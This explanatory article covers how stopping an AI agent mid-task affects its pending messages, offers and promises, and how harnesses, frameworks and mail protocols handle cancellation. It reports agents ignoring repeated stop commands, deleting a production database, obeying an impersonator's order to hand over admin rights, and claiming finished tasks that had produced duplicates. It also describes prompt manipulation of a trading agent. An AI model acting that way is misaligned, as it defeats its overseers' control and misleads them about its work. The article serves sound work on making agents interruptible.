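# Pending messages and promises when an AI agent stops before its task is done

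## What an agent leaves unfinished when it stops

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as email, calendars and payment systems. The model produces only text. A program around it, the harness, passes the model a request, runs any tool calls in the reply, returns the results and repeats. Joshi (2026) describes this loop in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*. When an agent "emails a caterer", the model writes a request to send an email and the harness runs it. The harness also keeps the queue of things not yet sent and carries out any stop.

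The agent works for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. A counterparty is anyone not on the principal's side who has dealt with the agent, such as an invitee, a seller or a customer. A stop is any end to the agent's work before the task is finished. A pending item is anything left unresolved at that moment, such as an unsent message or an offer that a seller can still accept.

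### Why agents stop

The user can cancel a task. Test scenarios in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that automatically generates safety tests for agents, include instructions to stop, pause, cancel, withdraw, hold or not continue, and demands for manual review. In each scenario the signal arrives while an operation is still pending. The agent fails if it runs the queued work, publishes results, resumes without clearance, or acknowledges the signal and then carries on. A user may also cancel only part of a task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests six models on web tasks in which users add to, revise or retract a request midway. The models often kept working from the old version of the request.

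Harnesses also impose limits. Joshi's cuts off a turn (the work between a user's message and the harness handing back control) after about 100 steps, and a spending cap can end it sooner. Some limits exist to make a person check on the agent. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggests that the company deploying an agent can make it time out periodically until a human reviews and reauthorises it.

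Other stops remove something the agent depends on. The software may crash or lose its internet connection. Someone may withdraw a permission, which Shavit and colleagues treat as a way to halt one category of action, such as spending money, while the rest continues. The provider may also pause the service. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 came back worldwide only on July 1, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems. Any agent running on either model lost it for reasons unrelated to its task.

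Sometimes the principal or the provider shuts an agent down because an outsider seems to have taken control of it. A shutdown can also be the attack itself. Perez recounts a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges, and the agent did.

Finally, the agent may give up. In one of the designs that Joshi catalogues, a turn ends whenever the model replies in plain text without calling a tool. A model that writes "I could not find a caterer within the budget" therefore ends its own work before the harness can run an end-of-turn check. The alternative is to require the model to call a special finishing tool, which lets the harness look for pending background work first.

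Which parts of the system still work after an agent stops depends on the cause. After a cancellation or a spending cap, the model, the harness and the email account all still work, and someone could use them to tidy up. After a crash, nothing runs until a restart. If the provider has paused the model, the harness can still reach the mailbox but can't write a sensible message. If the principal has revoked access to the mailbox, the agent can write messages but can't send any, including apologies. A compromised agent may still work perfectly, but nobody can trust what it sends.

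It matters that someone records why the agent stopped. Joshi's rule is that every turn ends with exactly one recorded reason, because otherwise a turn that finished and a turn that died look the same. The rule is easy to break, and Joshi's own harness stored a reply as complete when its connection had closed too early. Of the 30 items on Joshi's checklist, the harness failed 14, including the one on how a turn ends, passed 11, and was not tested on 5. Because this is one harness assessed by its builder, it shows that the confusion happens but not how often.

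### The parked car

When an automated vehicle's trip cannot or should not continue, a person or the automated system brings it to what engineers call a minimal risk condition. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard known as J3016, defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" intended to reduce the risk of a crash. Depending on what has gone wrong, the car may stop in its own lane, get out of the traffic first, or drive itself back to a depot. If the main power supply has failed, it may need a backup supply to get that far. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body, has a slightly wider definition that covers "a collision or other loss". Stopped conditions now vary enough that AVSC (2025), an industry group for automated vehicle safety, has issued a taxonomy of them for driverless vehicles.

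An agent may not be able to reach a stable stopped state the way a car can by parking. A parked car is all in one place and sends nothing more, and other drivers can see it and steer round it. A stopped agent may still have messages in transit on other firms' servers, and the people waiting for its next email cannot see that it has stopped. Perez describes what remains after a halt: "Pending actions continue; completed changes remain."

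A driverless taxi that pulls over also leaves a passenger waiting. But SAE International classes responding to customer requests and breakdowns as "fleet operations", the work of managing a set of vehicles. The minimal risk condition covers only the vehicle and the risk of a crash. When an agent that writes to people and negotiates with them stops, most of the problem is the kind that the driving standard assigns to the fleet operator.

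One distinction from the driving debate does apply to agents. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), pointed out that if the minimal risk condition is whatever state a given system can reach, then every system reaches it by definition. He proposed separating the attainable condition, which is the best the system can manage given its own faults, from the expected condition, which is what a working system should manage in that vehicle on that road. A car that loses its sensors when it hits a deer may stop in a live lane with its flashers on and call for help. That meets the attainable condition but not the expected one, because a working system could have driven the same car to the shoulder. Likewise, a harness that can cut off its model but can't list the open offers has reached an attainable condition, but people holding those offers could reasonably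 expect more.

Perez compares agents to older machines whose shutdown the law has had to address. Operators of a chemical plant must shut equipment down in a set order because an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process kept in check. Order also matters when an agent stops, because it leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, and a clean stop has to close each one in turn. The railway, which Perez calls "the bridge to agentic AI", adds a need for coordination. Halting one train affects the others on the network, so drivers and controllers have to act together. Both seem to be better comparisons for an agent than the car. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to "come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including the Act, and reports that none defines a safe state.

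### Two invitations out of five

Shavit and colleagues described this problem early, in a 2023 white paper. In a section on interruptibility, the ability to turn an agent off, they call for a graceful shutdown that the user can trigger at any time. This is difficult when someone terminates an agent in the middle of a sequence of actions. Their example is an agent that is scheduling a five-person business meeting and has sent only two of the invitations.

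The proposed solution is for the agent to always prepare a fallback before it needs one. In the example, the fallback is an already running script that would automatically tell the two invitees that the agent has terminated, so the meeting may not take place.

The proposal's strength is that a prepared script does not need the model, so it would still work during a pause like the one in June 2026. Running without the model also creates weaknesses. The script needs a working email account, so it fails if the principal has just revoked that permission. It needs an up-to-date list of recipients, so the agent has to revise the script after every invitation. And it has no information about what the principal wants, which is presumably why the notice states only that the meeting *may* not occur. If the agent was offline for only two minutes, two people have received a worrying email unnecessarily.

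Shavit and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They note that fallbacks become harder to maintain as the agent's sequences of actions grow more complex, and that in some circumstances a graceful fallback might itself need an agent, perhaps a separate one, to carry it out. They list this as an open question. The example leaves out deeper obligations, since nobody in it has received an offer of money that they could accept tomorrow, and the agent has promised nobody anything beyond the meeting itself.

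### Four kinds of pending item

Pending items differ in whether anyone outside knows of them, and in what that person may do about them.

A **queued message** is one that the agent has submitted for sending but that has not gone out. The recipient does not know it exists, so they cannot rely on it or do anything about it.

A **scheduled post** is also unseen, but it goes out at a set time, whereas a queued message goes out when its turn comes. Another company's publishing service may hold the post and will release it whether or not the agent still exists. Outsiders can't act on it until it is published, but then anyone may, including people who have never dealt with the agent or its principal. The time to intervene with either kind is before the commit point, after which the sender's system can no longer prevent the item from taking effect.

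The recipient of an **open offer** knows about it and can turn it into an agreement by accepting it. They can do this without asking whether the agent is still running, and they may have no way to find out.

The recipient of a **promise** also knows about it, but has nothing to accept. They can expect the thing to happen, plan around it, complain if it doesn't, or release the promiser from it. If the agent goes silent past the promised date, it breaks the promise, whereas an open offer stays open.

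The same message can change from one kind to another. An email offering a caterer a price is only a queued message while it sits in the outbox, and the principal could delete it without the caterer knowing. Once delivered, it becomes an open offer. If the caterer accepts, it becomes two promises, one to cook and one to pay.

### A workshop, stopped on Tuesday at 10:00

In this invented example, an agent organising a five-person workshop for its principal stops on Tuesday at 10:00. It has sent two invitations and queued three more. An announcement is due to go out on Wednesday at 09:00. The agent has made a caterer an open-ended offer of $4,200 and promised a speaker travel confirmation by Thursday. A venue is holding a room until Friday at 17:00.

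| Item | Who outside knows of it | What they may do | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three queued invitations | Nobody | Nothing | Depends on the queue |
| Announcement, Wednesday 09:00 | Nobody yet | Nothing until it appears | May publish itself |
| $4,200 offer | The caterer | Accept it | Stays open |
| Travel confirmation by Thursday | The speaker | Wait, plan, complain, or release the agent | The promise is broken |
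| Venue hold to Friday 17:00 | The venue | Keep the room free | The hold ends |

The table omits the two invitations already sent because, as messages, they are finished. But the two recipients believe there is going to be a workshop and may be turning down other things for that day. The principal may owe them a notice, a message explaining that the agent has stopped and what that means for them, even if nothing remains in the queue.

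The venue hold differs from the rest because the venue made the promise and the principal benefits from it. Until 17:00 on Friday, the venue may be refusing other bookings because of the hold. After that, the principal may no longer have a room.

The announcement has the earliest fixed date, 23 hours after the agent stops. If it goes out and the three queued invitations do not, the public will learn of the workshop before most of the people meant to attend it. The offer to the caterer has no deadline, so the caterer could accept it that afternoon or a month later.

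The right treatment of each of these items depends on why the agent stopped. If the principal stopped the agent because the workshop is off, the three queued invitations are now false, but if the agent reached its spending cap, the workshop is still on and they are only late. Somebody opening the log at 10:05 needs to know why the agent stopped, and they can't tell from a log that records the run as "completed".

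## Whether stopping the agent stops its messages

Stopping the agent can stop a message only before the message's commit point, the point after which sending can't be undone. If the three queued invitations have already left when somebody opens the log at 10:05, the stop can't recall them, whatever the reason for it.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a July preprint that tests the stop controls in agent software, defines the commit point as the moment when the tool performing an action can no longer revoke it on its own. For an email, that is when the tool hands the message over for delivery. For a payment, it is the request that captures the money. Writing a message and asking for permission to send it both come before the commit point.

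When an agent schedules a message through a mail provider, the commit point depends on whether the provider will delete the message on request before sending it. If it will, the principal can still stop a Wednesday message as late as Tuesday night, and the commit point is the moment the provider releases it. Otherwise, the commit point is the moment the provider accepts the message, even if delivery is a day away.

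### One invitation on its way out

Suppose the stop arrives while the agent is sending the third workshop invitation, to a guest called Chen.

| Where the invitation is | Does a stop catch it? |
|---|---|
| The model is still writing the tool call | Yes, if the harness discards the unfinished reply |
| The harness has the call but has not run it | Yes, if the harness checks for a stop before every call |
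| The email tool is running | Only if the stop reaches the running code |
| The request has left and no reply has come back | No, and the sender can't tell whether it arrived |
| The provider is holding the email for a set time | Only if someone asks the provider to delete it |
| The provider has passed it to Chen's mail server | No |

Parts of an unfinished reply can still arrive after a stop. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) aborted requests to vLLM, a program for running language models, in 18 trials. The receiving software still got a total of 170 tokens (word fragments) from work that the abort should have ended. A harness that keeps reading the reply after asking the model to stop could receive the rest of a tool call, so it has to check for the stop again before running anything.

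Once Chen's mail server has the email, the principal can only try to recall it, and the recall will fail unless the system holding the email by then carries out the request.

### Where the queue is kept

Sometimes the queue is only a plan, such as "next, invite Chen, Dana and Eli", in the model's context (the text that the harness sends with each request). Any stop that ends the calls to the model also ends this queue. After that, nobody can list what was in it without reading the transcript. If the harness crashes before saving the transcript, the plan is lost, and Chen, Dana and Eli never hear about the workshop.

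A queue in the harness is easier to inspect. If it exists only in the program's working memory, a crash destroys it. If the harness writes it to disk, it survives, and a restarted harness may, for example, send three leftover workshop invitations even though the principal cancelled the workshop before the restart. A harness that saves its queue therefore also has to save a record of the stop.

Stopping the agent doesn't by itself stop Wednesday's announcement, because the post is in a queue on the provider's server that has no link to the agent's session. Cancelling the post takes a separate request to the publishing service, with working credentials and some way to identify the post. If the principal responds to a misbehaving agent by revoking its access first, the agent can no longer delete the post. Unless the service deletes scheduled posts along with the access, the principal then has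 to log in and remove it by hand.

### What frameworks do with work already running

Most developers build their harness on a framework, a library with built-in functions for pausing, cancelling and timing out a run. Khan tested six open-source frameworks to see whether those functions do what their names imply.

Each probe is a small program in which an ordinary function stands in for the agent's step. The tests use no language model, so a failure can't be blamed on model behaviour. The "email" is a line that the function adds to a log at the commit point. Before running a probe, Khan defined what would count as a failure, such as a line that appears after the caller has been told that the run is over, so the result is either yes or no.

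| Framework | Cancelled while a tool is running | Deadline passes | Resumed after a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Action still lands | Action still lands | Action happens twice |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Action still lands | Passed | Passed |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Action still lands | Action still lands | Passed |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Action still lands | Passed | Passed |
| CrewAI | Action still lands | Caller waits, then action lands | No result |
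| LangGraph.js | Action still lands | Action still lands | Action happens twice |

The failures across the cancellation column depend on how the developer wrote the tool. In the five Python frameworks, the tools that failed ran on a worker thread, which Python can't interrupt from outside. The framework reported the cancellation to the caller, but the thread kept running and finished its work. When Khan rewrote the tool in Python's asynchronous style, in which code regularly hands back control so that a cancellation can reach it, LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI SDK all cancelled cleanly. The JavaScript version of LangGraph failed even with asynchronous code. An operator who presses "cancel" usually doesn't know which kind of tool is running.

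Timeout results varied more. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in run timeout in the versions tested, so Khan imposed a deadline from the surrounding program, and the action happened after the deadline. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late work had finished. The OpenAI SDK passed partly because it won't let a developer attach its timeout to a tool it can't cancel. That seems a good choice, since the developer finds out while writing the program.

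The duplicates on resumption occur because LangGraph restarts a paused step from its beginning, repeating anything the step did before the pause. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, the step containing the pause ran again every time, while actions in steps that had already finished ran only once. A developer can therefore avoid the duplicates by sending the message in a separate step. Khan also found that in all five frameworks with an approval gate, which makes an action wait for a person's decision, other actions running in parallel could go ahead during the wait.

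These probes, which Khan repeated in at least three separate computing environments, show that the failures exist but not how often real users encounter them. A search of public bug reports found thirteen direct cases, two of them about cancellation, including a LlamaIndex task that ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or timed out. Khan also distributes a tool that repairs these faults, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the work.

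When anything still takes effect after the stop, it is usually a single action. In the workshop example, Chen gets an invitation and the other two guests don't. But if the agent had used one tool call that loops over all three addresses, all three invitations could go out after the stop.

Khan ran the same kinds of probe on Temporal, an engine that many developers would suggest as the fix. Temporal records the result of every completed step, and after a restart it reads that result instead of repeating the step. This removed the duplicates on resumption, but the other two faults remained, both of which Temporal's documentation describes. A running step receives a cancellation only if it sends regular signals, called heartbeats, to the engine. A step with heartbeats stopped without acting, while the same step without them acted after the cancellation. A step that ran past its deadline also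 completed its action.

### Writing each message down before sending it

A durable outbox is a saved list of messages that sits between the agent and the mail provider. It works like this:

1. The agent's tool call adds a row to the list, with the recipient, the text, an identifier for the message, the run that created it and the status "queued". No email leaves yet.
2. A separate sending program picks up the row and changes its status to "in flight". It saves that change to disk before it contacts the provider.
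3. When the provider confirms that it has the email, the program changes the status to "sent".

After a stop, someone can read the list without the model to see which messages have left ("sent") and which have not ("queued"). Only the rows marked "in flight" are uncertain, and there should be few of them.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how much a record of this kind helps. Xu built a harness that logs each action before and after performing it, injected crashes and other faults, and compared the full design with versions that lacked parts of it. Without the log and its related safeguards, all 170 of the relevant actions took effect with no final entry in the harness's records, compared with none under the full design. Removing them also reduced successful recoveries after a crash from 300 out of 300 to 200 out of 300.

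Xu removed four related features together in that comparison, so the numbers don't isolate the effect of the log. The actions were also updates to a small test database on one machine, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. With all its safeguards, the full design handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the loosest version. This slowdown won't matter for an agent that sends five invitations, but it might for one that handles thousands of support tickets.

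### A crash between sending and recording

Now suppose the Tuesday stop is a crash. At 09:59:58 the sending program marks Chen's invitation "in flight". At 09:59:59 the provider accepts the email. At 10:00:00 the program dies, before it can mark the invitation "sent". It restarts at 10:05 and finds the invitation still marked "in flight".

The program would find the same row if it had crashed a second earlier, before contacting the provider. If it assumes the email wasn't sent, it sends another and Chen may get two, but if it assumes the email was sent, Chen may get none. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling company agents, lists five points at which a crash leaves this sort of gap, from the moment the software claims permission for an action to the moment before it saves the reply. The list comes from reading the code, not from staging crashes.

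The order in which the program saves its data also matters. Khan reported a LangGraph bug in which the software saves a finished step's results and the next checkpoint in no fixed order. After the same crash, one machine repeated the step's external actions and another did not.

One solution is an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiving service carries it out at most once. The restarted program sends Chen's invitation again with the same key. If the provider has already received that key, it only returns the original result; otherwise, it sends the email.

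Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works by having nine models carry out tasks in a simulation of six services, including email, billing and social media, where requests failed in twelve different ways. Offering keys on every action that could otherwise be duplicated lowered the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%, and the models attached the keys in 98% of cases without any other change.

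The remaining duplicates came from misused keys. Some agents sent the first attempt without a key, and in two cases an agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request produced a duplicate. The harness should therefore choose the key and keep it fixed. Khan suggests using either a name for the action, such as "refund" with the order number, or a hash, a short code computed from the request's contents. The name is safer for invitations, because an agent that rewrites Chen's invitation after a restart will probably word it differently, which would change the hash.

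Keys work only if the provider supports them. Li modelled the simulated services on common industry practice, and the ordinary version of the email service did not support keys. Without a key, the program has to check its record against the provider's, which for email usually means searching the Sent folder.

Reconciliation works well when an action has gone through but the reply is lost. In Li's test of this fault, the six strongest models checked before retrying and made duplicates in 0.5% of cases, while two weaker models made them in 18%. But when the original request was slow and still on its way, the six strongest models made duplicates in 56% of cases. Even GPT-6 Astra, the best of the six on this fault, made them in 25%.

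Li proves that checking alone cannot close this gap. The same timeout can occur when a request is lost and when it is delayed and will go through after a time δ. If λ is the lag before a sent email shows up in the Sent folder, every search gives the same result in both cases until δ + λ has passed. An agent that always finishes the job when the request is lost must resend within some time T. If δ is greater than T + λ, the agent has seen no difference by then, so it also resends when the request is only delayed, and Chen gets two emails.

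If the provider guarantees that no request stays in transit longer than some limit Δ, the program can wait for Δ + λ and then check whether the request took effect. Few services publish such a limit. In Li's test, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute and then resent a slow request produced a duplicate. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting one hour got the action done exactly once in 84% of cases and took about 50 minutes on average. Keys that the harness attached automatically raised this to 94% and cut the time to a minute and a half.

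Checking records that lag can be worse than having none to check. Agents duplicated 31% of actions when the records lagged but only 13% when there were none, because without records they usually asked the simulated human operator. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so its closing message is poor evidence of what Chen received.

Xu also found that avoiding duplicates does not establish what happened. With the log and keys in place but the lookup switched off, none of the 100 known crashes after an action produced a duplicate, but all 100 remained unresolved.

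After a crash, the program can resend the invitation with the same key to make sure it goes out. If someone has cancelled the task, resending could invite Chen to a workshop that is no longer happening. The program should then only check whether the invitation was sent, because the principal still needs to know whether Chen is expecting a workshop. If it finds nothing, it should leave the row marked as unknown. It can check again an hour later, since nobody is waiting to resend.

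### Refusing work from a cancelled run

Idempotency keys prevent duplicate messages, but they don't stop a cancelled run from sending a message for the first time. To prevent that, the harness needs a fence, a check that blocks every action from a cancelled run. The fence must sit outside the run, at the last point before the message is sent, because Khan's results show that code inside a cancelled run may keep executing.

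Khan's repair tool, SoundGate, is a small separate program that does this. Every tool must ask it before acting. SoundGate refuses an action if someone has cancelled the run, if it has already released the same action, or if a person has rejected the action, checking in that order. If the action needs approval and has none yet, SoundGate holds it. Otherwise it releases it. When a leftover thread wakes up at 10:03 and tries to invite Chen, SoundGate refuses at the first check because the run has been cancelled. Khan reports that SoundGate blocked every failure the probes had found and added about a thousandth of a second per action.

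That result depends on every tool checking with the gate before it sends anything. A tool that a developer forgot to connect to the gate will still send its email. Khan addresses this by having the operating system block all network traffic from the tools except to the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error the first time it tries to send.

The fence also can't take back an action it has already released. If SoundGate releases Chen's invitation just before the principal presses "cancel", the email can still go out afterward. And because the gate saves each release to disk and refuses repeats even after a restart, a crash between the release and the send means that Chen gets nothing. Khan accepts omissions so that no action happens twice. For an invitation, an omission may be worse than a duplicate, because Chen has no way to notice it.

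SoundGate does not save the messages it is holding for approval, so a restart erases them. This is safe in that none of them go out, but someone still has to check the outbox to learn that three people were waiting for invitations. A cancelled run also can't send an apology, because the fence blocks everything it sends. Any notice to the two guests who already have invitations has to come from a different run or from a person.

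A fence on the whole run blocks too much when the principal changes the task without ending it. Suppose the principal moves the workshop from Thursday to Friday while three invitations for Thursday are waiting. The run should continue, but the old invitations should not go out. Zhang and colleagues handle the equivalent problem in software that serves language models. They separate a request, which uses memory and computing time, from a version, which has the authority to publish results. When the user changes the instructions, the server first moves to a new version. Anything carrying the old version number immediately loses its authority, even if its computation is still finishing. The server then works out which old results the new version can reuse.

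In tests that replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents, a vLLM implementation of this approach published no obsolete output. The new version also began responding a median of 17.1% sooner than when the server aborted the old request and started from scratch.

Zhang and colleagues' system handles model output, and their study did not involve sending email, but the rule carries over to an outbox fairly directly. Each row would store the version number of the instructions the agent was following when it wrote the message, and the sending program would compare that number with the current one just before contacting the provider. The Thursday invitations would fail the comparison. In their scheme, a pause leaves the old version in force, so version numbers alone would not hold back a paused agent's queue. Whether to send those messages is a separate decision.

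### Passing the stop to other agents

The workshop agent may have asked another company's agent to book the speaker's travel. Stopping the first agent doesn't stop the second, which runs on someone else's computers and may have its own queue.

The Agent2Agent protocol, a standard that lets agents from different companies hand each other tasks, includes a request to cancel a task. The remote agent should try to stop, but the protocol doesn't guarantee success, and the agent can reply that the task can no longer be cancelled. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, similarly lets the side that made a request send a cancellation notice. The receiver should stop work, but may ignore the notice if the work has finished or can't be stopped.

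That version also has an experimental feature for long tasks. A server that accepts a cancellation must mark the task as cancelled, and the mark stays even if the underlying work runs to completion. The mark therefore doesn't show whether the work stopped, and a principal who wants to know whether the travel agent bought a ticket has to ask the agent or the airline.

Someone also has to send the cancellation, and an agent that has crashed or lost its network connection can't. The outbox could list delegated tasks next to messages, so that whoever clears up on Tuesday can see which other agents to contact. Some of the public complaints that Khan collected came from users whose cancellation never reached the deepest agent in a chain, even within a single framework.

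### Telling the model to stop

Everything so far assumes that the stop command goes to the software. Many users will instead type "stop" or "never mind" into the chat, and then the outcome depends partly on the model.

The nearest measurements come from *When Users Change Their Mind*, the April 2026 test in which users changed a web task midway. In its retraction tests, the user first asks for too much, such as a search with an unnecessary filter, and drops the extra condition when the agent is about 60% of the way through. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 85 of 165 tasks with the retraction and 50 without it. Mistral Large 3 completed 32 with it and 21 without. The models clearly made some use of the retraction, but the best one still failed almost half the tasks.

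Those failures are hard to interpret because the models would have failed some of the tasks even with clear instructions. Dropping a filter is also a much smaller change than cancelling a job.

One of the paper's worked examples is closer to the problem of pending messages. An agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user told it to start from a different place. In the failed run, the model received the correction, but the old starting point stayed in the web form and the agent reported the times from there. An agent told that a workshop has moved to Friday could likewise agree to the new date while three email invitations for Thursday stay in the queue.

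The best-known case of an agent failing to stop happened in February 2026. A director of AI alignment at Meta was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her Gmail inbox when it began deleting her emails in bulk. She repeatedly told it to stop, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. She had to end the program from her computer, and by then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

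*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported failures between people and AI agents into twelve types. Failed attempts to stop an agent fall under "intervention or handoff failure", along with attempts to override it or hand over to a person that don't restore human control. This type includes 42 incidents. In 25 of them the agent was working closely with the user, often as a chatbot that ignored objections, and in 17 it was acting largely on its own. The counts come from incidents that reached the news or a public database, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

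A more frequent type, with 60 incidents, is "no timely intervention", in which people can see the failure but have no real chance to act before it takes effect. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. A stop button doesn't help much at that speed, so the protection has to come earlier, from limits on what the harness lets the agent do without asking.

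Wang and colleagues argue that users lack controls between handing over a task and shutting the agent down entirely. They also point out that a prohibition typed into the prompt reaches the model the same way as every other instruction, so the model weighs it against the rest. This may be part of what went wrong with the inbox. The harness may have passed on the director's messages too late, or the model may have read them and continued. A stop command that the harness recognises and acts on before the model sees it would avoid both problems.

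Ending the program on her computer worked because the agent was issuing the deletions from there. It would not have stopped instructions already waiting somewhere else. In another incident in the collection, an attacker got into a trading agent's dashboard and used deceptive prompts to make the agent move funds. The instructions sat in an unwatched queue until 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200, had left the wallet.

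## What can be taken back after a message is sent

Mail programs, chat services and social networks often offer to "undo" something that the user has already sent. The word covers four operations, which leave the recipient in very different positions:

- Delaying a send: the provider waits before passing the message on, and drops it if the sender objects in time. The recipient never gets it.
- Recalling a message: the system that holds the delivered copy deletes it. The recipient may have read it first.
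- Deleting a public post: the service removes the post from its own pages. Screenshots and quotations stay where they are.
- Compensating: the message or action stands, and the sender does something further to repair its effect, such as sending a correction or a refund.

### Why ordinary email has no recall

Email usually travels between servers that belong to different organisations, using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (Klensin, 2008, *RFC 5321*). The sending server names the sender and recipients, transmits the text and signals the end. The receiving server then replies with a three-digit code. If the code begins with 2, the receiving server has accepted the message and must either deliver it, retrying after temporary failures, or report the failure to the sender. If the code begins with 4 or 5, the receiving server has refused the message and must not try to deliver it later, so the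 sending side remains responsible for it.

Every receiving email server has to support nine commands, and none of them can recall a message. The closest is a reset command, which cancels a message still being sent but has no effect on one the server has already accepted. A recall command would let an outside computer delete mail from somebody's mailbox, so every server would need a reliable way to check who sent the command.

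*Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025) calls the moment a server accepts a message a "formal handoff of responsibility". A message may pass through several relays, with a handoff at each. The IETF, which sets internet standards, has approved this draft revision of the email standard.

Once an email is sent, its delivery doesn't depend on the program that wrote it. If a guest's mail server was down at 09:55 on Tuesday, the principal's mail server will keep trying to deliver the invitation after the agent stops at 10:00, possibly for days.

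### Delays that look like an undo

Gmail cannot recall a sent message (University of Alaska, *Undo Send in Gmail*). Its "Undo Send" button works by holding the message for a few seconds before sending it. The user can set this delay to 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds (Google, *Send or unsend Gmail messages*), and the default is 5 (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*).

Gmail's 30-second window for undoing a send helps a person who spots a mistake right away, but it does little for a principal who discovers at 10:00 what an agent sent overnight. Google describes the Undo button as part of the Gmail website and app, so mail that a developer's harness sends through a programming interface may not get the same delay.

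Some mail servers let software cancel a message in a similar way. Jenkins and Newman (2019), in *RFC 8621*, define how a mail program submits messages to its user's own server under JMAP, a newer mail protocol. Each submission has a field called "undoStatus" with three possible values:

- "pending": it may still be possible to cancel.
- "final": the server has passed the message to at least one recipient in a way that nobody can recall.
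- "canceled": the sender cancelled in time and no recipient will get the message.

A server that can't unsend messages always gives their status as "final". On other servers, the mail program can try to cancel a message by changing its status from "pending" to "canceled". If the change succeeds, no recipient has received the message. If it comes too late, the server returns an error. A "pending" status doesn't guarantee that the message can still be canceled, because the standard lets a server leave that status in place after canceling has become impossible. After the agent stops, the harness should therefore try to cancel the message and record the result.

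The standard also specifies that deleting an email from the mailbox, or deleting the record of its submission, doesn't cancel the submission. A clean-up script that deletes the agent's outgoing emails after a stop could therefore erase the evidence while the invitations still go out. If the agent sends one email to five guests, the status becomes "final" as soon as one copy has left for good. If it sends five separate emails, the principal may still be able to cancel the other four after one has gone.

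### Recall in Outlook

Microsoft's Exchange Online, the hosted mail service behind many companies' Outlook accounts, can delete a sent message from the recipient's mailbox because Microsoft runs both that mailbox and the sender's. Once the sender starts a recall in Outlook, the service tries to delete the original from each recipient's mailbox for up to 24 hours, according to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*. The sender can also replace the original with a new version. By default, the recall removes messages that recipients have already read, although Outlook's dialog box still indicates otherwise. An administrator can limit it to unread messages.

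Recall doesn't reach every copy. Copies forwarded by the recipient or by an inbox rule stay. If the recipient's mailbox is under a legal hold, the message still turns up in legal searches. Recall also fails for mailboxes on a company's own servers. Practical 365's *Follow Up Improvements for the “New” Message Recall* lists default settings that allow recall for 365 days and don't alert the recipient. Administrators have been able to turn on such alerts since Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024).

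Until summer 2026, Exchange Online could recall messages only within one organisation, a limit Microsoft attributed in 2023 to "privacy and legal reasons". Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online*, a notice of July 10, 2026, scheduled recall between organisations for release between mid-August and early September. The feature is off by default. An administrator at the receiving organisation has to turn it on and list the outside organisations whose recalls it will accept. Messages that leave Microsoft 365 cannot be recalled, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging*.

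A reply on Microsoft's community site, apparently from an employee, said that people attempt millions of recalls a day and 98% succeed. That figure covers only attempted recalls, and staff who know that recall doesn't work outside the company have little reason to try it on messages to outsiders. Deleting a message that the recipient has already read presumably counts as a success too.

The service drops the recall request after processing it, so the mail log shows the request's status as "Failed" even when the recall succeeded. The true result is in a separate detail field. An agent that checks only the status would wrongly conclude that the invitation was still in the guest's mailbox. If the agent sends from a shared mailbox, which seems likely, the recall works, but a person connected to that mailbox can't open the recall report.

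| Where the email is | What the sender can do | Can the sender change the text? | What the recipient may already have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, during the delay | Cancel for 5 to 30 seconds | Yes, it returns as a draft | Nothing |
| JMAP server that supports cancelling | Cancel until the server releases it | By cancelling and sending a new one | Nothing, if the cancellation succeeds |
| Exchange Online, same organisation | Recall for 365 days by default | By recalling and replacing it | The content, if read, and any forwarded copies |
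| Exchange Online, another organisation | Recall if that organisation allows it | Only if recall works | The content, if read, and any forwarded copies |
| Any other server that has accepted it | Nothing | No | The whole message |

### Chat messages and public posts

A chat service or social network usually holds every user's copy of a message, so the operator can delete it everywhere on its own system without another company's help. Each operator sets its own time limits for editing and deleting, and can change them. An agent's developer therefore needs to check each service's current limits and record them next to the tool that posts there, because the limits in the model's training data may be years old.

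Deleting a post doesn't remove copies outside the service. A phone may have shown the first line in a notification, and other people may have quoted the post. The service may also have emailed it to followers, in which case the rules for email apply to that copy.

*POLAR* (2026), a paper on screening agents' actions for risk, explains that in the classical theory of automated planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state that existed before it. Deleting an announcement can restore the web page but can't undo people's having read it, so whether deletion meets this test depends on whether the state includes what people have read. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which proposes a common way to declare how reversible each of an agent's tools is, therefore addresses disclosure explicitly.

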